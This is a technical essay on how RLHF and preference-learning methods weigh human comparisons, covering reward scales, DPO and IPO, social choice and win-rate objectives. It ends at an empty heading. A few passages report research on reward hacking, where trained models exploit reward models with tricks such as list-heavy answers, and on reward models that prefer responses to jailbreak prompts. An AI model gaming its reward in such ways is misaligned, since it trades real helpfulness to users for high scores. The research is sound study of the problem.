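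The defence also assumes that a policy can improve its response to one prompt without affecting the others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27 ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell. This suggests that training trades performance on some prompts for performance on others, though a higher loss on one example doesn't prove that users would like the new response less.

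One remedy for the arbitrary unit is to fix the amount of KL divergence instead of β. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number then leaves the best policy unchanged. This makes training runs with different reward models easier to compare. But the fixed amount is an average over prompts, so the relative sizes of the gaps still determine how the divergence is divided among them. In the example with β = 1, the spelling prompt accounts for 97 per cent of the total divergence.

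### Unanimous votes

If every labeller prefers the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. In practice the gap stops growing when training ends or when a penalty on large weights limits it, so its final size depends more on the training settings than on the labellers.

Unanimity is common because a pair with only one comparison is always unanimous. A network that could memorise the dataset would keep widening every gap in score. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers doesn't prevent this. If one answer in ten is a coin flip, the predicted probability can never exceed 95 per cent, so an infinite gap still fits best for any pair whose vote is more lopsided than that.

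Reward models can also give vastly different scores to responses that no labeller would have compared. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model with 2 billion parameters gave "LOVE" 4.56 and gave its lowest-ranked answers, which included slurs and words for violent crimes, about −9.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies odds of about 1.4 million to one that a labeller would prefer "LOVE" to one of those answers. The order is sensible, but no preference dataset could support those odds. The ten models also ranked the answers very differently from one another, even when the models came from the same developer.

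Large gaps in score weaken the KL penalty. As the gap between two responses grows, π* gives the worse one a probability close to zero, whatever the value of β. DPO is especially prone to this problem because it fits the policy itself to the unanimous pairs. The problem may be smaller with a separate reward model that is trained only briefly, because the model then underfits and the gaps stay moderate. NVIDIA, for example, trained the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade for a single pass over the data.

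In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues developed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which keeps the gaps finite by replacing the logistic loss in DPO with a squared one. In the version that Raheja and Pochhi give, the loss is (g − 1)², where g is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The gap that minimises the average loss is then the margin of the vote, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.98 for the spelling prompt and 0.20 for the dose. The spelling slip therefore still has about five times the weight of the overdose.

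### Standardising within a group

GRPO standardises the scores of the responses to each prompt. Subtracting the mean does no harm, since it only removes a constant that the data do not determine, but dividing by the standard deviation discards the overall size of the differences between the scores for that prompt.

If half the responses to each prompt contain the flaw, the standardised scores are +1 and −1 for both the spelling slip and the overdose. The eleven-to-one ratio disappears, but the overdose still has no more weight than the spelling slip. Standardising also gives the same spread to the scores of equally good responses, even if those scores differ only because of small errors in the reward model.

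The standardised scores also depend on how common a flaw is. If one response in eight has the flaw, it gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, whether the flaw is a wrong letter or a wrong dose.

### Which responses the developer sampled

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward model depends on which responses appeared in its training data, while a pairwise preference model essentially does not. They prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses the developer sampled. Changing the sample changes those averages, so the scores may have to change too.

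The three poems from the previous section show how much this can matter. With equal sampling, B scored higher than the rhyming poem A, even though most people prefer A, because the sample included C, the misspelt copy of B. By the result of Munos and colleagues, A scores higher than B if fewer than one in nine of the sampled poems are copies of C, and B scores higher if more are. A policy could therefore still be trained on a ranking caused by its earlier spelling mistakes after it has learned to spell.

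The sample makes no difference if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove that the fit then recovers the true scores up to a constant, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that when the model does not hold exactly, some other sample of the same responses would give different gaps between scores.

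Both results assume unlimited data and a network that can represent the best fit. Munos and colleagues accept that a pairwise model trained on limited data also depends on the sample, because it is more accurate for the kinds of pairs that are common in its training data. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than a reward model's, and suggest that developers could keep adding data to one pairwise model over several rounds of training. They say a reward model has to be relearned each round. This claim seems too strong when the log-odds are nearly additive, since the scores would then barely change.

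### What unlimited comparisons settle

A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions would fit even unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible given different kinds of data from tasks with many steps, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). A trajectory here is a complete episode from its starting state, and a fragment is any part of one.

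| What people compare | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Bonuses that add the same total to every trajectory; rewards for steps the agent cannot reach |
| Fragments, without noise | The unit and rewards for impossible steps; in some tasks, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
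| Lotteries over trajectories, without noise | The unit; the same bonuses; rewards for unreachable steps |

The first row is consistent with the earlier finding that comparisons between clips of equal length leave a constant undetermined, because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, including empty ones. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment shows whether that step's reward is above zero.

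Noisy comparisons settle the reward's unit, which lotteries leave open, because the theorem assumes that the amount of noise is known. If labellers became twice as consistent without changing what they wanted, a developer who still assumed the old noise level would infer rewards twice as large. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

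Ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome, as with the per-prompt constants in one-step RLHF. Most of the ambiguity in the table also leaves the best policy in a longer task unchanged, though noise-free comparisons are not enough to identify that policy when outcomes depend on chance. This ambiguity is harmless only in the environment where the developer learned the reward. If rewards depend on the state that an action leads to, two rewards that are equivalent in a simulator can make different actions best for a real robot whose movements have slightly different effects.

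### When the curve is unknown

The link function turns a score gap into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic one, mostly for convenience. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence against this choice. The amounts their labellers would pay have a distribution with a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But their chart pools thousands of different pairs, so its shape also depends on which pairs they chose.

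Kallus shows how to train a policy without choosing a link function. The simplest of his three methods fits an increasing curve to the votes for each candidate policy, then picks the policy whose curve fits best. This can work because score gaps add up. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time and A beats C 70 per cent of the time, then a 70 per cent vote corresponds to twice the gap of a 60 per cent vote, whatever the curve. With enough such triples, the data determine the gaps up to a common unit, and that unit doesn't matter when the KL budget is fixed. Kallus tested the methods on artificial data and on the open model Qwen3, and describes the experiments as a proof of concept.

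A better link function would not correct the weight given to the overdose. With the normal curve in place of the logistic one, the spelling gap is still nine times the dose gap. Any increasing curve gives a larger gap to the pair with the larger majority. Kallus also assumes that one link function applies to every prompt. In the example, labellers are far less reliable on doses than on spelling, so a method with a single curve would treat the difference in reliability as a difference in quality.

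Zhang and Ying's algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) doesn't estimate gaps, because it needs to know only which of two versions of a policy is better. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and asks a judge to compare batches of outputs from the old and new versions. It repeats the comparison with fresh batches and takes a majority vote. It then moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the new version wins and in the opposite direction if it loses. Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, apart from an error that depends on the batch size and the number of votes.

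Comparing batches could also restore information about importance to the data. A judge who notices a spelling slip in one batch and an overdose in the other has to decide which is worse. The proof assumes that the judge prefers the batch with the higher average reward more often than not, but Zhang and Ying doubt that people can average accurately over large batches. Small batches are easier to judge, but the worse policy can then look better by chance. The error bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a serious drawback for a language model with billions of them.

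## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 unit of utility from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 40 per cent lose 5. A majority prefers A, but A leaves the average user worse off by 1.4, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. If the minority lost only 1 unit each, the average user would gain 0.2. Users who never make mistakes would vote 60 to 40 for A in both cases, so we can't tell from their votes whether A helps or harms the average user.

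Mistakes can reveal how strong people's preferences are if people make fewer of them when more is at stake. Suppose each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with their own utilities as the scores. Users who gain 1 from A pick it 73 per cent of the time, and users who lose 5 pick it less than 1 per cent of the time. A then gets 44 per cent of the votes and loses. If the minority lost 1 each instead of 5, A would get 55 per cent and win.

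This information is incomplete. A's share would still be 44 per cent if the minority lost 50 units each, or if everybody lost 0.24. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that votes do not determine average utility unless the link function is linear. People can also be very consistent about things that hardly matter to them, such as a spelling slip, and then the noise in their choices is a misleading guide to how much they care.

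### The score as an election result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, their mood or the instructions they received. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who can't afford college without it.

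They prove that reward learning in this situation ranks responses by their average win rate. The best-fitting scores reproduce the average win rate of every response y, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

Here z is a response drawn from the comparison data, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of all labellers' votes that y wins against z. The left side rises with r(y), and every response is compared with the same pool of responses, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

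The average win rate is also a voting rule, called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. The difference in points between two candidates depends on how many others the voter ranks between them, not on how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. If a student who needs a grant to attend college and a student who finds it mildly interesting each move it from last place to first, they raise its score by the same amount.

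The score still orders responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every response and are independent of one another. Information about the grant breaks this condition because a few students value it far more than the rest. The order can be wrong even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. This happens with the three poems from earlier if the people who like rhyme care about it enough. The rhyming poem then wins every majority vote and has the highest average utility, but the fitted score puts the unrhymed poem first.

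*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how the Borda count can favour a response that nobody likes much. A third of users give a long summary a utility of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third give the short summary 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0. The rest give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1, but the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others and so gets the highest Borda score.

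That lead is so small that, with a KL weight of 1, training would raise the odds of a medium summary by only about 1 per cent. Maximising average utility would lower them by 28 per cent, so training does little harm here but misses an improvement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voters can also manipulate a Borda count. A labeller who likes A best and B second can help A by voting against B in every comparison, even when they like the other response less.

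### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(a ≻ b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a response's results are closer to 50–50 than its mean would suggest, the network can fit them by giving it a larger s. Another version learns the probability of each of several fixed scores.

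They tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The training data did not record which instruction applied. They then checked whether each reward model scored a safe response higher than a harmful one for prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards (jailbreaks). The cautious versions in the table rate a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

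| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

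Learning a distribution reduced the jailbreak rate only after the researchers added the cautious rule, and they did not train a chatbot on these scores. The distributions were more clearly useful for detecting disagreement. In the mean-and-spread model, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

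Caution could make the outcome in the grant example worse. If ordinary advice is worth about the same to every student, information about the grant varies most in value from student to student, and a chatbot that scores advice by its worst results will leave that information out.

### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a developer could lose by training on comparisons from people who disagree. In the paper's model, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))). A larger η means more consistent choices. If users pick the worst possible response over the best 1 per cent of the time, η is about 4.6.

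The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. Gölz and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and look for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means the method could lose half of the achievable utility.

Some loss is unavoidable when each user answers only one question, because the logistic curve flattens. With η at 4.6, a utility gap of 0.01 moves the vote about 1.15 percentage points away from 50–50, while a gap 100 times larger, of 1, moves it 49 points, only 43 times as far. *The Sign Estimator* similarly reports that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

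Now suppose 2.3 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response. The remaining users get nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. Users' choices between any two responses then split 50–50, so no method can tell A from the rest. But A's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the others' 0.0098. A method would have to guess, and with many responses to choose from, it would rarely pick A.

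The general formula for this ratio is (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is close to η/2 when η is large. The table gives the worst-case distortion for large η. Game-based training here means Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
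| Reward-based (RLHF and DPO) | Between about η and a multiple of η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without bound if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently |
| Game-based | About η/2 | About η/2 |

For η = 4.6, game-based training guarantees at least 43 per cent of the achievable average utility, while reward-based training without a KL limit guarantees at least 18 per cent.

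The KL limit hurts reward-based training because the scores may depend mostly on responses that the policy can't use. For example, a reference policy might give responses A and B half the time each and almost never give C. For 96 per cent of users, A is worth 0.22, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. For the other 4 per cent, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B beats C 4.9 per cent of the time and A beats it 4.6 per cent of the time, so B gets the higher score.

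A KL limit of log 2 lets the policy put all its probability on A or all of it on B, but very little on C. Reward-based training selects B, which has an average utility of 0.04, although A's is 0.21. Game-based training compares A and B directly and selects A, because A wins 70 per cent of the votes.

This example requires developers to collect comparisons of responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Developers more often sample responses from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. The ratios also depend on where each user's utility scale has its zero, which comparisons do not reveal.

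### What pairs of responses hide

A developer who knew which group each labeller belonged to could fit a separate score for each group. But preference datasets often don't record who gave which answer, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that a developer cannot identify the groups from anonymous pairs. For example, long and short answers would split the vote 50–50 if half of labellers liked long answers and half disliked them equally strongly, but also if nobody cared about length. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the related problem that a split vote may come from lasting differences between people, from undecided people who had to choose, or from both.

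Asking people to pick the best of three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose half the labellers score a long answer 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, and the other half give the opposite scores. If people choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, long and short answers each get 44 per cent of the votes and medium ones get 12 per cent. Labellers who didn't care about length would give each a third.

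Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics which shows that one such choice per person is enough to recover the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires unlimited people, sufficiently varied responses, and scores that are weighted sums of known features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for normally distributed utilities. Choices between two responses can't show whether people who like one response also tend to like another, but choices among three can. The formula for learning a spread of scores avoids this problem by assuming no such correlation.

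Chidambaram and colleagues simulated two groups of users with exactly opposite personalities and collected one choice from each user. Models trained on choices between two options predicted the two groups' choices with 52 and 55 per cent accuracy. Models trained on choices among three options reached 58 per cent for both groups. Models given the true groups reached 76 and 77 per cent, so adding a third option helped only modestly.

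Developers could instead record which judgements come from the same person. Someone who prefers a long answer to a medium one will probably prefer a medium one to a short one, and such patterns reveal groups of people with similar tastes. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO approximately. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes.

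Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the opening example, because their developer can ask about any combination of features. It can ask some people whether they would still choose B if B were also slower, and others whether they would choose it if it were ruder. People who lose 5 from A will stay with B through more of these changes than people who lose 1. The model also gives everyone's tastes the same overall strength, which fixes in advance how one person's gains compare with another's losses.

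### Average, vote, separate models or personal ones

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average score across users. Comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant, as they do for a pooled score. These constants do not affect how responses rank by average score, but they can change which group counts as worst off, so maximising the lowest group's score has no definite meaning. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem, and they see no strong reason to weight people unequally.

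But an average doesn't reflect how gains are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would prefer the equal outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Voting gives everyone the same influence however strongly they feel, and it works with the data that developers already collect. The Borda count favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable, though critics say this rewards blandness. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a score. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The Copeland rule would put the rhyming poem first. Neither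 rule protects a minority with much more at stake, like the students who need the grant.

A developer can protect minorities by modelling groups separately. Chidambaram and colleagues train a policy for each group they detect, then look for a single policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the difference between its scores for its own best policy and for the shared one, so the arbitrary constant in the scores cancels. With simulated users based on opinion polls from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. But this rule protects a tiny group as much as a large one, which is more desirable when the group needs financial aid than when it wants the chatbot to insult people.

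Personalisation avoids the compromise. The college chatbot could ask about a student's income and mention the grant to those who qualify. Since no user provides enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, personalised systems usually learn a few dimensions of taste common to their users and estimate each user's position on them from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A user's own preferences are also a poor guide when the answer could help them harm somebody else.

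### Arrow's theorem and comparisons between people

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while meeting all of these:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
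- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting on pairs does not always produce a ranking, as the cycle among Ann, Ben and Cleo showed. The Borda count always does, but it violates the second condition, since adding misspelt copies of one poem can change the order of the other two. A real reward model can violate the first condition as well. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a score built from a fixed set of features can rank B above A even when every labeller prefers A, because the same parameters must also fit the other comparisons.

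Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Averaging people's utilities meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because the collective order of A and B also depends on how much each person gains or loses. It meets a looser version of the second, in which that order depends only on people's utilities for A and B. But averaging requires knowing how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns, even with numerical utilities, if each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. The theorem also doesn't rule out a majority vote between two responses, or a personalised system, which needs no collective ranking. Majority voting among more than two responses can also work if preferences follow certain patterns, for example if everyone has an ideal length for an answer and likes answers less the further they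 are from it.

Some economists have argued that comparing utilities between people has no scientific meaning. The usual reply is that people make such comparisons all the time, and few would doubt that a grant matters more to a student who can't afford college than reading an irrelevant paragraph does to one who can. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and collective preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the collective is indifferent whenever every individual is, then collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how to compare different people's utilities.

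Training methods make this decision implicitly. Pooled Bradley–Terry scores measure strength of feeling by consistency, so a careless labeller has less influence than a careful one who cares just as much. Asking people what they would pay gives more influence to those with more money. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range avoids both problems, but it gives a person who barely cares about the answer as much influence as one who depends on it. In the opening example, rescaling each user's utilities for A and B to run from 0 to 1 turns the average loss of 1.4 from choosing A into an average gain of 0.2.

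## Choosing what to maximise: the average score or the chance of winning

Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and a developer knows every score, the developer still has to decide what to maximise. The usual objective is the policy's average score, but its win rate, the probability that its response beats another policy's, is just as natural a goal. Zeng and colleagues give win rate, as judged by people or another model, as the measure for a model after RLHF. A developer who follows the standard recipe therefore trains for average score but reports win rate, and one policy can have a higher average score than another but a lower win rate.

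### An example with three responses

Munos and colleagues show the disagreement with three responses whose scores are 0, log 2 (about 0.69) and log 9 (about 2.20). For a question the model can't answer reliably, these could be, in order, a wrong answer, "I don't know" and the right answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the right answer beats the wrong one 90 per cent of the time and beats "I don't know" 82 per cent of the time. "I don't know" beats the wrong answer 67 per cent of the time.

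Munos and colleagues allow only policies that give the lowest-scoring response exactly twice as often as the highest-scoring one. In the example, this means that a guess is right one time in three. The model can guess, say "I don't know", or do each some of the time. The average score of guessing is

⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × log 9 = 0.732

which is higher than the 0.693 for "I don't know". But the probability that "I don't know" beats a guess is

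⅔ × 2/3 + ⅓ × 2/11 = 50/99

or 50.5 per cent. The policy with the lower average score wins slightly more than half the time. Guessing has the higher average because the right answer scores so far above everything else, but a large lead wins only one comparison.

The two goals would agree if the model could always give the best response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher score has a better chance of beating any opposing response, so the highest-scoring response also has the highest win rate against every opponent. The goals can conflict only when giving the best response more often means also giving a bad one more often, because the choice then depends on how far apart the responses' scores are.

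Language models routinely face such limits because they don't know every answer and use the same parameters for every prompt. The KL penalty can have the same effect. Munos and colleagues describe a reference policy that gives the wrong answer twice as often as the right one, with a heavy penalty for changing that ratio and none for changing how often the model says "I don't know". The best policies are then close to those in the example.

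### A family of objectives

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put both goals into one formula. The developer picks an opponent μ and a function Ψ that never decreases, then maximises

E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where y comes from the policy and y′ from the opponent. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) is r(y) − r(y′). The average of r(y′) doesn't depend on the policy, so this is the usual expected score. If Ψ(q) is just q, the objective is the win rate. Another option is log q, which some developers have used to transform scores. The table shows how much each choice rewards an improvement in a response's chance of winning.

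| Chance of winning | Log-odds (usual score) | Logarithm | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 2.40 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| From 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The usual score rises almost six times as much when the chance of winning goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent as when it goes from 50 to 60 per cent, although the first change affects the result of fewer than one comparison in a hundred. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this may be undesirable and prefer to maximise the win rate. The win rate also has the advantage of being bounded, so the KL penalty still restrains the policy when a vote is unanimous.

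The formula for the best policy is the same as before, with the score replaced by g(y), the average of Ψ over the opponent's responses. For the win rate, g(y) is the probability that y beats the opponent. A developer could use that number as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but IPO reaches the same policy directly from the comparisons. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The loss is

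( h − 1/(2β) )²

which is the squared loss from before with β on a different scale.

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer B to A. IPO raises the log-odds of B over A by the margin of the vote, 0.4, divided by 2β, or 0.2/β. The win-rate objective gives the same increase, because against an opponent that gives each response half the time, B wins 60 per cent and A wins 40 per cent, and the difference divided by β is 0.2/β. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, IPO produces a policy that gives B 88 per cent of the time. The usual objective with the same β produces one that gives B 99.98 per cent of the time, though the same β is a weaker penalty there because score gaps are larger than win-rate gaps.

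When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the choice of Ψ can change which response is best, even for a policy with no restrictions. Suppose the opponent gives two responses equally often. Response P beats the first 99.9 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent of the time, while response Q beats each 70 per cent of the time. Q has the higher win rate, 70 per cent against 65, but P has the higher average log-odds, 3.0 against 0.85.

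Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report a similar reversal in a small experiment with four responses. IPO favoured the response that beat each of the others 75 per cent of the time. DPO favoured one that beat another 99 per cent of the time but lost to each of the remaining two 75 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute DPO's choice to the lopsided 99 per cent, but the sampling or the optimisation must also have contributed. With equal sampling, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, so DPO should have favoured the same response as IPO.

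### What the opponent changes

Against a fixed opponent, the win rate is still an ordinary reward, because it gives each response a single, unchanging number. The developer needs no new theory to maximise it, but must choose the opponent.

In the example with three responses, if the wrong answer is worth 0 and the right answer is worth 1, a guess is worth ⅓ on average. Saying "I don't know" is then the better policy if it is worth more than ⅓.

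| Reward | Worth of "I don't know" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.315 | Guess |
| Win rate against an opponent that is always wrong | 0.417 | Say "I don't know" |
| Win rate against an opponent that guesses | 0.346 | Say "I don't know" |
| Win rate against an opponent that is always right | 0.205 | Guess |

Against an opponent that is always right, a guess wins 23 per cent of the time and "I don't know" wins 18 per cent. Taking risks can improve a weaker policy's chance of winning, just as a losing football team sends its goalkeeper forward in the last minutes. A developer who compares every response with one from a much stronger model may therefore encourage guessing unintentionally.

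The usual score avoids this problem because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the opponent only adds a constant. But 0.315 isn't the correct figure either, because that depends on whether the user would rather hear "I don't know" or a guess that is right one time in three. Someone asking when a film came out might take the guess, while someone asking about a drug dose should not, and comparisons of finished responses may not distinguish these two users.

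Win rate also ignores the size of an improvement. Once a policy beats its opponent 99 per cent of the time, further progress can add at most one percentage point to its win rate. This is a weak argument for the usual score, though, because a gap in score measures how consistently people vote, not how much they gain.

A developer can keep the comparison informative by replacing the opponent as the policy improves. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, take this to its limit. Ordinary IPO uses comparisons that the developer collected beforehand. Their online version samples both responses from the current policy and asks a preference model which is better. The loss has the same form, but the reward for a response is now its chance of beating the current policy, which changes whenever the policy does. Training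 can settle only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π) / β )

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so no formula gives it directly. It is the equilibrium of a game, and finding it requires different methods. The usual objective is less sensitive to this change. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the ordinary RLHF solution is still a point where DPO can settle when its data come from the current policy.

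### Transforming the score

A developer who already has a Bradley–Terry reward model can change the objective by applying a function to its scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the score with

log σ( r(y) − r(y_ref) )

where y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the probability that y beats y_ref, so it belongs to the same family, with Ψ(q) = log q and a single response as the opponent.

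The logarithm can be derived by defining a "good" response as one that people would prefer to the reference response. The goal is a policy that samples from the starting model's good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model, π_ref(y), times its chance of being good. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, this policy is optimal if the reward is the logarithm of that chance.

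Suppose one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10 if it uses raw scores and by 1.01 if it uses transformed scores. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, which makes a factor of 10 hard to justify.

The logarithm also helps to combine goals. Suppose response A beats its reference 90 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 90 per cent on harmlessness, while response B does so 45 and 99 per cent of the time. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives A an 81 per cent chance of being good in both respects and B a 45 per cent chance. This assumes that judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for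 any given response.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, their reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At every level of KL divergence, transformed scores produced a higher win rate over the starting model than raw scores did, and the trained models relied less on tricks such as turning every answer into a list. Subtracting the reference score without taking the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it lowers the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Taking the log-sigmoid without a reference, which compares every score with an arbitrary zero, made results worse.

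In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)), averaged over several reference responses. This is the reward model's estimate of the win rate. They trained Gemma2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, for one pass over the prompts. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, and the researchers adjusted the results for length.

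| Reward | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, from Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Estimated win rate | 70.8% |

The raw score performed very badly, but the third row suggests that the meaning of the reward had little to do with the failure. Rescaling shrinks all the gaps between rewards by the same factor, which acts much like a stronger KL penalty. The penalty in these runs was very weak (β = 0.005), and Fu and colleagues found in a separate test that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped the raw score. They add that their method mainly keeps later checkpoints from getting worse and hardly improves the best checkpoint of a run. It also helped less with GRPO and with Qwen3-4B.

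### The argument that only win rate counts

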